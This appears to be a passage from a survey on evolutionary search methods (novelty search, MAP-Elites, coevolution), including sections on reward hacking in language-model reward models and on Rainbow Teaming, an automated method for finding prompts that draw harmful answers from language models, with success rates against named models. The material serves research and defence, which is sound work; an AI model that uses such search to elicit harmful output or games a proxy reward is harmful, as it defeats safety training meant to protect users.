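In 1997, Faustino Gomez and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to catch simulated prey. When they started with the full task, evolution tended to settle on mechanical routines, such as moving back and forth. They got better and more general hunters by starting with an easy version and making the prey harder to catch in stages.

Someone has to design the stages, though, and a poorly designed early stage can lead evolution away from the final task. A population that has become nearly uniform in one stage may also lack the variation it needs for the next. Gomez and Miikkulainen dealt with this by evolving modifications to the best network found so far. Each stage also has its own score, which may have loopholes that evolution can exploit.

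### Why safe shaping doesn't help evolution

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping rewards, like the rewards for distance in the boat-race example, never change which behaviour is best. Their general formula for these rewards, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), includes a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. They also proved that any other bonus of this general type changes the best behaviour in at least some environments.

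Suppose there is no discounting and Φ takes the values 0, 3, 5 and 9 along a path. Each bonus is the change in Φ, so the bonuses are 3, 2 and 4, and their sum is the last value minus the first. If every attempt starts in the same state and ends where Φ is zero, the bonuses add the same total to all behaviours.

For the same reason, safe shaping is useless to an evolutionary algorithm that uses only the total score. It adds the same number to every candidate's total, which leaves their ranking unchanged. A reinforcement learning agent benefits because it receives each bonus right after the action that earned it, so it learns sooner which actions help. If an evolutionary trial stops when time runs out, candidates may end with different values of Φ. The bonus can then guide selection, but it can also change which candidate is best.

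The theorem is about the best behaviour, which a learner may never reach. Two shaped rewards can both be safe in this sense and still leave a learner stuck in different places.

### Several objectives

Multi-objective algorithms keep objectives separate instead of adding them into one score, and favour candidates that no other candidate dominates. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* lists benefits including more varied behaviours and less risk of getting stuck early. An additional objective can also guide evolution past the bootstrap problem.

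With many objectives, selection stops working well. If ten objectives are unrelated, the chance that one random candidate dominates another is 1 in 1,024, so on average more than 90% of the candidates in a population of 100 are undominated. A candidate can also be undominated without being good overall. If one objective is to avoid collisions, a robot that never moves scores perfectly on it and may survive for that reason alone.

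### Lexicase selection

Lee Spector introduced lexicase selection in 2012 for problems with many separate tests. To choose each parent, the algorithm puts the tests in a new random order and keeps only the candidates that do best on the first one. From these it keeps the best on the next test, and so on until one candidate remains. If several remain after the last test, it picks one of them at random.

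Suppose nine programs pass the same three easy tests, and a tenth passes only a hard fourth test. The tenth has the lowest total score, and selection in proportion to that score would choose it 1 time in 28. Lexicase selection chooses it whenever the hard test comes first, which is a quarter of the time. A partial solution to the hard part therefore survives and can combine with the others. Spector and Thomas Helmuth found that lexicase selection solved more programming problems than selection on total error did.

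Lexicase selection takes more computation than comparing total scores, and it needs separate test results, which a task with a single score doesn't provide. When results are exact measurements instead of passes and failures, candidates rarely tie, so the first test usually determines which one is selected. A later version therefore also keeps candidates that are nearly as good as the best on each test.

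Its main strength also makes it vulnerable to cheating. In the example, the tenth program would have been chosen just as often if it had passed the hard test through a loophole. If selection had been based on total score, cheating on a single test would have helped the program little.

### The shape of learned reward models

The landscape matters in the same way when a language model learns from a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. Noam Razin and colleagues proved in 2025 that learning can be very slow even when the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. This happens if the reward model gives almost the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to produce, because the landscape around the language model's current behaviour is then nearly flat. A less accurate reward model that spreads those scores further apart can work better.

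An extreme case is a perfect checker that awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a language model is right once in a thousand attempts, nearly all its answers earn 0. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU faced a similar plateau. Razin and colleagues also proved that a reward model can work well for one language model and badly for another, much as Altenberg's problem was easy only for the right search method.

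Flatness determines how fast a model learns, but a steep reward can still lead in the wrong direction. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. A language model then wrote *n* answers to each prompt, and the proxy picked the best. As *n* grew, the gold score at first rose with the proxy's score and then fell. It fitted the formula

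gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a different formula.

This resembles fitness-distance correlation, except that Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting point, so they didn't need to know the best possible answer. However, their curves describe the route that optimisation took, not the landscape on either side of it.

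Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues' 2024 definition of reward hacking requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some reference behaviour. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than that behaviour does. The ridge functions are a simple example of how a correlation over typical candidates may be a poor guide to the few a search will reach.

None of these three studies counts a proxy's local peaks, maps its plateaus or calculates a fitness-distance correlation, so alignment researchers may have overlooked these tools. They could try them on small tasks where the truly best behaviour is known. They would need to measure distance by the changes that training makes, since the original measure gave misleading results because it counted differing bits.

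## Searching for novelty and diversity instead of a goal

Kenneth Stanley helped build Picbreeder, the website where people breed pictures. According to Lehman and colleagues, he was breeding from a picture of an alien face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. He soon had a good picture of a car without having set out to make one. The experience gave him the idea for novelty search, which ignores the score and selects candidates that behave differently from earlier ones.

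Each Picbreeder image comes from a mathematical function that the user never sees. Users can start from a picture somebody else has published, so one lineage can include choices by several people who liked different things about the pictures.

### How novelty search works

Stanley developed the algorithm with Joel Lehman, who later led the collection of anecdotes. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, describe it roughly as follows:

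1. The researcher chooses a description of behaviour, which is usually a short list of numbers. For a robot in a maze, it could be the position where the robot ends up.
2. The program runs each candidate and records its behaviour.
3. It compares that behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive of past candidates, and computes a novelty score.
4. Candidates with high novelty become parents, and the most novel ones also enter the archive.
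5. The program repeats this until some candidate reaches the goal. It uses the goal only to decide when to stop.

The novelty of a candidate *x* is its average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μ_k)]

Here μ₁ is the most similar behaviour on record, μ₂ the next most similar, and so on. Suppose *k* is 2 and robots move along a corridor, where earlier robots stopped at 2, 3, 4 and 10 metres. A new robot that stops at 3.5 metres has a novelty of 0.5. One that stops at 7 metres has a novelty of 3, so it is more likely to become a parent, wherever the goal is.

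Without the archive, the population could drift back to places it had already explored. Lehman and Stanley set *k* to 15 and adjusted the archive's entry threshold automatically. The threshold fell by 5% if 2,500 candidates went by without a new entry, and rose by 20% if more than four were added.

Novelty search rewards new behaviour, which makes it more selective than trying every genotype, because many genotypes produce the same behaviour. For example, many neural networks drive a robot into the same corner, but after the first few, the rest score almost nothing for novelty. Selection then favours networks that get out of the corner.

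### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot with six distance sensors and four sensors that indicate the rough direction of the goal. They evolved the robot's neural network with NEAT, a method that starts with small networks and gradually adds to them. One version selected for novel final positions, another for final positions a short straight-line distance from the goal, and a third at random.

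Each run could test up to 250,000 networks. The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot had to move away from the goal before reaching it. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley also removed two of the hard maze's outer walls.

| Runs that solved the maze | Novelty | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
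| Hard maze, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

Novelty search was also about three times faster on the medium maze, averaging 18,274 evaluations against 56,334. Its successful networks were smaller, with about 25 connections instead of 67.

On the hard maze, selecting for fitness was no better than selecting at random. But fitness was measured by straight-line distance to the goal, which is a poor score for a maze. A score based on the remaining walking distance would have led robots around the dead ends. Computing it requires a map of the maze, and in most problems nobody has the equivalent of a map. The experiment shows that an obvious score can be useless, but it doesn't show that every score would fail.

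Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a two-legged robot, a harder problem because nearly all early controllers fall over. A fitness function rewards the controllers that fall furthest. Novelty search rewards falling in new ways, and once those run out, a controller has to stay upright to do something new. Over 50 runs, robots evolved with novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those evolved with the fitness function. The best distances were 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with fitness.

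### The case against ambitious objectives

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, draw a general claim about search from these results. The forms that lead to a complicated result often don't resemble it, just as flatworms don't resemble their human descendants. Fitness functions usually reward resemblance or closeness to the goal, so they may discard a form that a later step needs. More ambitious goals need more steps, which gives a fitness function more chances to make this mistake. Lehman and Stanley conclude that searching without aiming for such a goal may be the best way to reach it.

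They point out that biological evolution, mathematics, art and technology have all produced complicated things without a single final goal. Picbreeder is their small-scale example. The close ancestors of its recognisable pictures usually looked like something else, and users who set out to breed a particular kind of image were often frustrated. Brian Woolley and Stanley later used pictures that users had bred as targets for an automatic search. The search used the same algorithm and encoding as Picbreeder but could not re-evolve the pictures effectively.

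That experiment is good evidence that resemblance to a finished picture is a misleading score, but weaker evidence against goals in general. Every target was a picture that Picbreeder's users had already found, so the comparison leaves out the pictures they wanted but never got. The users also had goals, which changed over time, and their sense of which shapes were interesting heavily guided the search.

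In Avida, the hardest logic function evolved only in populations that also earned rewards for simpler ones. This fits the claim that ambitious goals guide search poorly, but the rewards for simpler functions were objectives too.

Even if ambitious objectives mislead search, novelty search may not reach them either. Lehman and Stanley tested this on 360 randomly generated mazes, this time evolving small programs instead of neural networks. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than selection for fitness or random selection. All three did worse as the shortest route got longer, and none reliably solved many mazes with routes of more than 80 steps. Lehman and Stanley accept that sometimes no method may be able to reach a specific, distant goal from a random start. This limitation matters more to an engineer who needs a particular antenna than to someone who would be happy with any interesting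 picture.

Critics have also objected that novelty is itself an objective. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective normally describes where a search should go, whereas novelty depends on where it has already been. This dispute is mostly about the meaning of the word "objective". The researcher still influences where the search goes by choosing how to describe behaviour.

### Large spaces and bad descriptions

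When two outer walls were removed, a robot could leave the maze and wander into empty space. Every new stopping place out there counted as novel, so robots were rewarded without learning anything about the maze.

Mouret and Clune write that novelty search does not work well in very large behaviour spaces. A result from Lehman and Stanley seems to contradict this. They described each run with 400 numbers by recording the robot's position 200 times, and novelty search still solved the enclosed hard maze without a significant loss of performance. The two views are compatible if the difficulty depends on how easily a candidate can do something new but useless, rather than on how many numbers describe its behaviour. The open maze needed only two numbers, but the robot could keep reaching new, useless positions because the maze had no limits.

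One remedy is to reward novelty only among candidates that meet a minimum standard. In the open maze, for example, robots that left the maze could score zero. This brings back a judgement about what is worth exploring, but a much looser one than a fitness function.

Lehman and Stanley also tried less informative descriptions in the enclosed hard maze:

| Description of behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
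| Exact final position | Solved in 39 of 40 runs, about 35,000 evaluations on average |
| Final square on a 4 × 4 grid | Still solved, about 117,000 evaluations on average |
| Fitness, which depends only on distance from the goal | Solved in 11 of 40 runs |

The grid has only 16 squares, but it still separates distant parts of the maze. If robots are described by their distance from the goal instead, a robot on the correct route gets the same description as one stuck in a dead end equally far from the goal. Once many robots have ended up in the dead end, reaching the correct route at that distance no longer counts as new.

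The description of behaviour can contain a lot of information about the solution. In the trap function from the previous section, the best string is 20 ones. If the description is the number of ones, there are only 21 behaviours, and novelty search spreads out to both extremes and finds the best string. If the description is the whole string, there are more than a million behaviours, and novelty doesn't distinguish the best one from the rest. The first description works because whoever chose it already suspected that the number of ones mattered.

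Novelty search is also a poor choice when the score is a good guide. To turn a random 20-bit string into all ones, a hill climber that counts ones needs about 60 flips on average, so there is no reason to explore anything else. Novelty search doesn't select for improvements to a solution after finding it. Lehman and Stanley suggest using a fitness function for the last stage, or selecting for fitness and novelty together. When Jean-Baptiste Mouret tried several combinations on the maze in 2009, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but adding fitness gave more exact ones.

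### MAP-Elites

Selecting for both novelty and fitness has a drawback if all candidates compete on the same score. Lehman and Stanley compared it to racing bacteria and butterflies against bears. The bears would win, and nobody would learn what a fast butterfly looks like. They solved this by letting candidates compete only with others that behave similarly.

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, present a simpler algorithm that does this, called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a fitness function and a few features of interest, such as a robot's height and weight. The features divide the possible robots into the cells of a grid, and each cell stores only the best robot found so far. The algorithm then works as follows:

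1. Create some random candidates, measure their fitness and features, and put each in its cell. If two belong in the same cell, keep the fitter one.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a mutated copy of its occupant.
3. Measure the copy's fitness and features to find out which cell it belongs in.
4. If that cell is empty, or its occupant is less fit, store the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
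5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until time runs out.

A made-up example with three cells shows why this helps. The fitness is a robot's speed and the only feature is its height.

| New robot | Short | Medium | Tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random: short, speed 3 | **3** | – | – |
| Random: tall, speed 6 | 3 | – | **6** |
| Copy of the short robot: medium, speed 2 | 3 | **2** | 6 |
| Copy of the tall robot: tall, speed 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
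| Copy of the medium robot: medium, speed 4 | 3 | **4** | 6 |
| Copy of the medium robot: tall, speed 8 | 3 | 4 | **8** |

The medium robot is the slowest when it first appears, but it survives because its cell is empty. One of its descendants becomes the fastest robot on the map. An algorithm that kept only the fastest robot would have discarded that lineage in the third row.

Mouret and Clune saw this on a larger scale when they evolved neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. The lineages of the best networks often passed through many regions of the map. In 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more of the map than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm did, and with better networks. It also found better single networks, although the ordinary algorithm was meant only to find the best one. Mouret and Clune call these data preliminary, and the retina problem is deceptive,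 which favours any method that keeps varied candidates.

The user has to choose the features, as in novelty search, and the number of cells grows quickly with each one. Three features with ten levels each give 1,000 cells, and six give a million. An empty cell can mean either that no such robot is possible or that the algorithm failed to find one.

### The robot that walked on its elbows

Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret used MAP-Elites in 2015 to help a six-legged robot cope with damage. Fitness was walking speed, and the six features were the fractions of time each foot touched the ground. Each feature had five levels, so the map had 15,625 cells. Evolution in a simulator of the undamaged robot filled about 13,000 of them with different gaits.

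When the real robot lost a leg or a motor, it tried the gait that the map predicted would be fastest. If that gait worked badly, the program lowered its predictions for similar gaits and tried another. It stopped when no untried gait was predicted to be much faster than the best one tested. According to Lehman and colleagues, the robot took less than two minutes to find a gait that worked.

If evolution had kept only the fastest gait, a broken leg might have ruined that gait and left the robot with no others to try. The program didn't need to identify the broken part, because it only measured how well each gait worked.

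One cell of the map was for robots whose feet never touched the ground. The team assumed it would stay empty, but evolution filled it with a robot that flips onto its back and walks on its elbows with its feet in the air. Its feet touch the ground at the start, but the measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second.

The team wanted as many kinds of walking as possible, and a gait that doesn't use the feet could be useful to a robot with damaged feet. The result would have been specification gaming if the team had used "no foot contact" to mean that a robot should fly or jump.

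### The gripper that was forced open

Carlos Maestre, Stéphane Doncieux and their co-workers used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The arm learned to push the box, grasp it and throw it into a basket. They then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box clumsily.

The researchers had disabled the motor that opened the gripper's fingers, but the fingers could still move if something else pushed them. MAP-Elites found a movement that hit the box with the gripper in just the right way to force the fingers apart, so that they held the box firmly. The arm could then carry it to many more places.

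Evolution towards a goal can also produce this kind of result. In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated arm to a target when evolution suddenly began to take five times as long. A bug had disabled the main motor, which turned the arm towards distant targets. The evolved arm turned its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, so that the whole robot swung round. In both cases, removing one way of doing the task left another that the researchers had not considered.

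### Images that fool classifiers

A search that keeps many different results is also useful for finding faults, because one fault reveals little about where the others are. In 2010, Heather Goldsby and Betty Cheng used novelty search to find hidden bugs in models of software.

Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune applied MAP-Elites to image classifiers in 2015. Each cell of the map represented one of the 1,000 categories a neural network could recognise, and fitness was the network's confidence that an image belonged to that category. They encoded the images as mathematical functions, as Picbreeder does.

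Many of the resulting images were abstract patterns that people would not recognise, yet the network's median confidence in them was 88%. For example, the network classified a pattern of yellow and black stripes as a school bus. Such stripes reliably indicate a school bus in photographs, but evolution could produce them without the rest of the bus, just as GenProg could produce sorted output without sorting anything.

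Nguyen and his co-authors then retrained the network with the fooling images as a separate category, and evolved new images to fool it. The network's median confidence on the new images fell to about 12%. They repeated this for 15 rounds with a network that recognised handwritten digits, and evolution could still produce images that fooled it with high confidence.

Clune's group also used a classifier's confidence to breed images in a system called the Innovation Engine. Some of these images did look like the objects the classifier labeled them as. The group entered a selection in a juried student art show at the University of Wyoming, which accepted it and gave it an award. Someone therefore had to look at a high-confidence image to tell whether it was a good picture or a meaningless one.

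### Rainbow Teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Developers of language models do this by looking for prompts that lead a model to give harmful answers. An automated search that optimizes only for success tends to find one weakness and then produce many small variations on it, which reveals little about the model's other weaknesses.

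In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) use MAP-Elites to search for prompts that draw harmful answers from a language model. Their map has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten categories of harm and ten styles of prompt. One language model rewrites a stored prompt to suit a different cell. The model under test answers it, and a third model judges whether that answer is more harmful than the answer to the cell's current prompt. If it is, the new prompt replaces the current one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how to adapt the method to other settings by supplying different features, a way to mutate prompts and a way to compare them.

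Samvelyan and colleagues have the judge compare two answers instead of scoring each one, for two reasons. First, language models' judgments match people's more often when they compare answers than when they grade them singly, which makes it harder for the search to exploit the judge. Second, a score with a fixed maximum stops being informative once many prompts have reached the maximum.

After 2,000 rounds, the search had found a prompt that worked for about 92% of cells against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and for about 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These are small models from 2023 and 2024. The percentages don't mean that the models usually gave harmful answers.

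Two variants that made less use of the map did worse. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other only modified prompts within their own cells. When the researchers searched for trivia questions that a model gets wrong, Rainbow Teaming filled 97% of the map, compared with 90% for a variant that wrote every question from scratch.

Enforcing diversity also lowered the success rate. The program normally discards a new prompt that is too similar to its parent. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike, because the search reused one effective prompt in many cells. A red team that compared the two maps only by success rate would therefore have chosen the less informative one.

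The judges can also overestimate how many prompts succeed. In a test on cybersecurity, an automatic classifier rated every prompt in the maps for four models as successful, whereas a human expert accepted between 80% and 94%. Even a full map does not show weaknesses that fall outside its 100 cells.

### Repairing the model and searching again

Samvelyan and colleagues also used the prompts to make a model safer. They collected 1,500 prompts from 15 separate maps for Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse those from 12 maps, and kept those from the other three for testing.

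| Prompts | Harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Held back from training, before training | 92% |
| Held back from training, after training | 0.3% |
| From a new search against the trained model | 39% |

The trained model did almost as well as before on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The last two rows differ by a factor of more than 100. The held-back prompts came from searches against the old model, so they tested weaknesses that training had just addressed. The new search could find whatever weaknesses were left. Hidden tests in program repair have the same limitation.

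Samvelyan and colleagues expect more rounds of searching and training to lower the 39% further, but they didn't test this. The digit classifier from 2015 gives some reason to doubt it.

RainbowPlus, which Quy-Anh Dang and co-authors published in 2025, modifies the method by storing several prompts in each cell instead of one, so a good prompt can be kept when a slightly better one is found. This gives a fuller picture of each weakness but leaves more prompts to check.

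### Many solutions instead of one

Diversity-based red-teaming builds on earlier research. Samvelyan and colleagues, who introduced Rainbow Teaming, cite Mouret and Clune as well as Lehman and Stanley, and call their work the first to use quality diversity for attacks on language models. Meta's 2024 report on the Llama 3 models cites both Rainbow Teaming and MAP-Elites in describing how the company generated prompts for safety training. Lehman had proposed this kind of use in 2019.

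Alignment researchers seem to have made much less use of the original purpose of MAP-Elites, which is to keep many good solutions instead of one. In one partial example from 2023, Herbie Bradley and co-authors, including Lehman, Clune and Stanley, used quality diversity to collect varied creative writing from a language model. The example is only partial because they collected different answers from one model rather than models that behave differently.

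Such a collection might have helped Karl Sims find creatures that walk. A 20-metre pole that falls over averages one metre per second, so ordinary selection would favour it and discard a short creature that walks at 0.3 metres per second. If MAP-Elites sorted the creatures by height, the pole would win only the cell for tall ones. The walker would keep the cell for short ones, because a one-metre pole averages just 0.05 metres per second by falling. Sims could then have picked the walker from the map without changing the score.

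This protection depends on the exploit working only in some cells. Twitching to gain free energy from Euler's method might have worked at any height, and MAP-Elites would then have filled the whole map with twitching creatures. Somebody also has to inspect the results, and a map of 13,000 gaits is too large to watch in full.

For large language models, the main obstacle is that each candidate would have to be trained, whereas a simulated robot can be tested in seconds. But developers already train several variants of a model before a release, as Meta did with Llama 4. They could sort those variants by behavior, such as how often they refuse or how readily they agree with the user, and examine the best of each kind before choosing one.

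## Coevolution of solutions and their tests

Rainbow Teaming trained a model to refuse the harmful prompts it had found, then had to search again for the remaining weaknesses. Coevolution automates this cycle, because the tests evolve alongside the candidates they judge. When many candidates share a weakness, any test that exposes it gets a high score and spreads. This is meant to keep any candidate from gaming its tests for long.

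### Hillis's sorting networks

Hillis (1990) tried this on sorting networks in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. A sorting network is a fixed list of exchanges, each of which compares the numbers at two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Shorter networks are better. For 16 numbers, people had cut the number of exchanges from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

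Hillis first evolved networks without evolving the tests. He ran a population of 65,536 networks on a grid, each with 60 to 120 exchanges, for up to 5,000 generations. All of them started with the 32 exchanges that begin most of the best known networks, which gave the search a good deal of human help. A network's score was the share of a random sample of lists that it sorted correctly. The best network he found had 65 exchanges.

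Populations of sorting networks got stuck on local peaks, and most of the testing was wasted. After a few generations, nearly every network could sort nearly every list, so their scores barely differed.

Sorting networks for three numbers have the same problem. A network that sorts all eight lists of three zeros and ones will sort any list of three numbers, so those eight lists are enough to test it completely.

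| Network | Exchanges | Lists it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 1st and 2nd, then 2nd and 3rd | 1 1 0 |
| Right to left | 2nd and 3rd, then 1st and 2nd | 1 0 0 |
| Three exchanges | 1st and 2nd, 2nd and 3rd, 1st and 2nd again | None |

A random list has only a one in eight chance of exposing the flaw in either of the short networks. With 16 numbers there are 65,536 possible lists, and a nearly correct network may fail very few of them.

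Hillis then added a second population, which he called parasites, to the grid. (The parasites in Tierra, by contrast, evolved without anyone planning them.) Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, scored by how many of them the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. Parasites that exposed a flaw shared by many networks scored well and multiplied, so the flawed networks lost their advantage.

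With parasites, the best network had 61 exchanges, one more than the best known at the time. Runs also kept changing after tens of thousands of generations. Each generation needed less computation because a few well-chosen lists were enough to test the networks.

Hillis gives the best network from each method but no averages over many runs. He had also tried varying the tests over time and across the grid without evolving them, but doesn't report how well that worked. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from varying the tests rather than from evolving them.

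The test lists evolved, but the rule for judging the output stayed fixed. A fixed rule was safe here because an exchange can reorder numbers but can't lose any. Evolving the lists would not have helped with GenProg's faulty sorting program, because its empty output passed the ordering check on every input.

### Cycling, disengagement and mediocre stable states

Suppose evolution has not yet found the three-exchange network. If most networks work from left to right, the list 1 1 0 spreads among the tests because those networks fail to sort it. Right-to-left networks sort that list correctly, so they take over. The list 1 0 0 then spreads, and left-to-right networks return. Each change improves scores against the current tests, but the population only cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

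The cycle depends on forgetting. Once 1 1 0 has disappeared from the tests, networks that fail it are no longer at a disadvantage.

Another failure, disengagement, happens when one side wins every contest. Every member of a side then has the same score, so selection has nothing to act on. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, demonstrate this with two populations of 25 strings, each 100 bits long. A string beats any opponent that has fewer ones. When mutation was equally likely to write a one or a zero, both populations reached 100 ones. When it wrote ones 75% of the time in one population and 25% in the other, they disengaged. Mutation alone then pulls them towards 75 and 25 ones, so even the winning side ends up well short of 100.

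One remedy is to stop rewarding tests for defeating everybody. In *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), Cartlidge and Bullock took the idea from real parasites, which do badly if they kill their hosts too quickly. If a parasite wins a share *x* of its contests, its fitness is

*f* = 2*x*/*v* − *x*²/*v*²

where *v*, the virulence, is between 0.5 and 1.

| Share of contests won | Fitness at *v* = 1 | Fitness at *v* = 0.75 | Fitness at *v* = 0.5 |
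|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

At the lowest virulence, the ideal test is one that half the candidates fail. This keeps selection working but discards any test that every candidate fails. Someone looking for serious faults should save a copy of those tests first.

The same formula can lead to what a 1998 paper by Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack called a mediocre stable state, in which both sides keep getting good scores but neither improves. For example, a test that amounted to guessing a coin toss would get the top score at *v* = 0.5 because every candidate would pass it half the time, but candidates would learn nothing from it. Ficici and Pollack proposed adding a third population, so that a test has to be easy for a friendly population and hard for a hostile one. This rules out the coin toss, which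 is equally hard for both.

### Robots that hid the food

Coevolution can also produce behaviour that nobody asked for. Dario Floreano, Sara Mitri and co-workers in Lausanne evolved robots that searched an arena for food and could see one another's blue lights. In a 2007 experiment with food and poison, unrelated robots that competed individually evolved misleading light signals, and the group found less food.

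Mitri, Floreano and Laurent Keller followed the process more closely in 2009. At first the robots flashed at random. Successful robots gathered at the food, so the light was brightest there, and other robots could use it to find the food faster. Because the robots competed for food, selection favoured those that gave off less light near it.

The robots were scored only on finding food, but hiding their light helped them because the other robots had evolved to follow it. As the light became a less reliable guide to food, hiding it helped less, so selection for hiding it weakened, and the robots never completely stopped emitting light.

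### Scores that cannot show progress

In an ordinary genetic algorithm, a rising score shows that candidates are getting better at whatever the score measures. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller pointed out in 1995 that this isn't true in coevolution, because a candidate's score depends on opponents that are also evolving. If the members of one population play each other and every game has a winner and a loser, the average win rate is always one half, however well they play. With two populations, one side's score can fall because the other has improved. Researchers call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

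To measure progress, Cliff and Miller saved old opponents and plotted how well current individuals did against them. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, distinguish local, historical and global progress, which are improvement against current opponents, past opponents and all possible opponents, respectively. Nobody can test against all possible opponents, so researchers estimate global progress using opponents from separate runs.

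Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack wanted a setting where the true quality of every player is known, so in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001) they defined number games. A player is one or more numbers, and higher numbers are better. The algorithm is given only the winner of each game. Noble reports some of the results in *Co-evolutionary Design II*. When each player was a single number from 0 to 100, both populations reached the maximum with 15 opponents per player but kept disengaging with one.

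In other versions, each player has ten numbers, and only one of them decides a contest. If it is the number on which the two players differ most, populations specialise in a few numbers at a time and neglect the rest. If it is the number on which they differ least, selecting the winners can make players worse. The following example uses two numbers per player and starts from (6, 7), which total 13.

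| Newcomer | Opponent | Numbers compared | Newcomer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 9) | (6, 7) | 9 beats 7 | 11 |
| (4, 4) | (2, 9) | 4 beats 2 | 8 |
| (1, 5) | (4, 4) | 5 beats 4 | 6 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 5) | 2 beats 1 | 3 |

Every newcomer wins, but the total falls from 13 to 3. A match between (2, 1) and (6, 7) would have revealed the decline, because (6, 7) wins it. Noble reports that selection, not random drift, lowered true quality in simulations of this kind of game.

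The rule is artificial, but real games have the opposite difficulty because nobody knows the players' totals. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (Richter, 2015) gives the example of a player who wins all four matches in a five-player tournament. The result doesn't show whether that player is good or the other four are poor.

### The hall of fame

Rosin and Belew (1997) adapted Cliff and Miller's way of measuring progress to help produce it. Their "hall of fame" stores good individuals from earlier generations, and new candidates are tested against both stored individuals and current opponents. In the example with three numbers, storing both 1 1 0 and 1 0 0 ends the cycle, because only the three-exchange network sorts both.

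They also proposed competitive fitness sharing, in which the candidates that beat an opponent split the credit for it. In the earlier lexicase example, each of the nine programs that passed the three easy tests would get a third of a point, and the one that passed the hard test would get a full point.

A hall of fame grows every generation, so researchers usually test candidates against a random sample of it. If the hall of fame holds 1,000 opponents and each candidate faces ten, each opponent has only a 1% chance of being in a given sample. Doing well against past opponents from the same run also doesn't guarantee doing well against opponents from outside it.

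Nolfi and Pagliuca compared a hall of fame with three other methods on simulated predator and prey robots. All four eventually produced global progress, but the best one doesn't store old opponents. It keeps 80 robots on each side. Copies of ten of them evolve for 20 generations against ten strong opponents and are then tested against all 80 opponents. A copy replaces one of the worst robots only if it does better overall, which removes changes that helped only against the ten training opponents.

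Like hidden tests in program repair, this check weakens if selection keeps using its results, so the 80 opponents have to keep evolving too.

### Deciding what counts as a solution

A hall of fame preserves opponents, but somebody still has to decide how to combine the results against them. This is a made-up game from Noble's lecture, with each strategy's payoff against the others:

| Strategy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Total | Worst result |
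|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| B | −2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| C | −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A has the highest total, mainly because it beats C heavily. D never loses, and it beats A. Which strategy is better depends on what the player wants.

Pareto coevolution postpones this choice by treating every opponent as a separate objective. A dominates B and D dominates C, but neither A nor D dominates the other, so selection keeps both A and D. In 2001, Jason Noble and Richard Watson found that this method produced better poker strategies than ordinary coevolution. With many opponents, however, hardly any candidate dominates another, which is the usual weakness of multi-objective selection.

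Ficici argued that the choice is part of the problem, and called it a solution concept, meaning a rule for which candidates count as solutions given the results of all possible contests. The solution is A if the rule is highest average payoff, and D if it is best worst case. D also satisfies a third concept, Nash equilibrium, because if both players use it, neither can gain by switching alone. A company worried about typical users might want A, while one worried about a determined attacker should want D. An algorithm that selects for average payoff may therefore work correctly and still discard the strategy its designer needed.

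### Self-play and adversarial training

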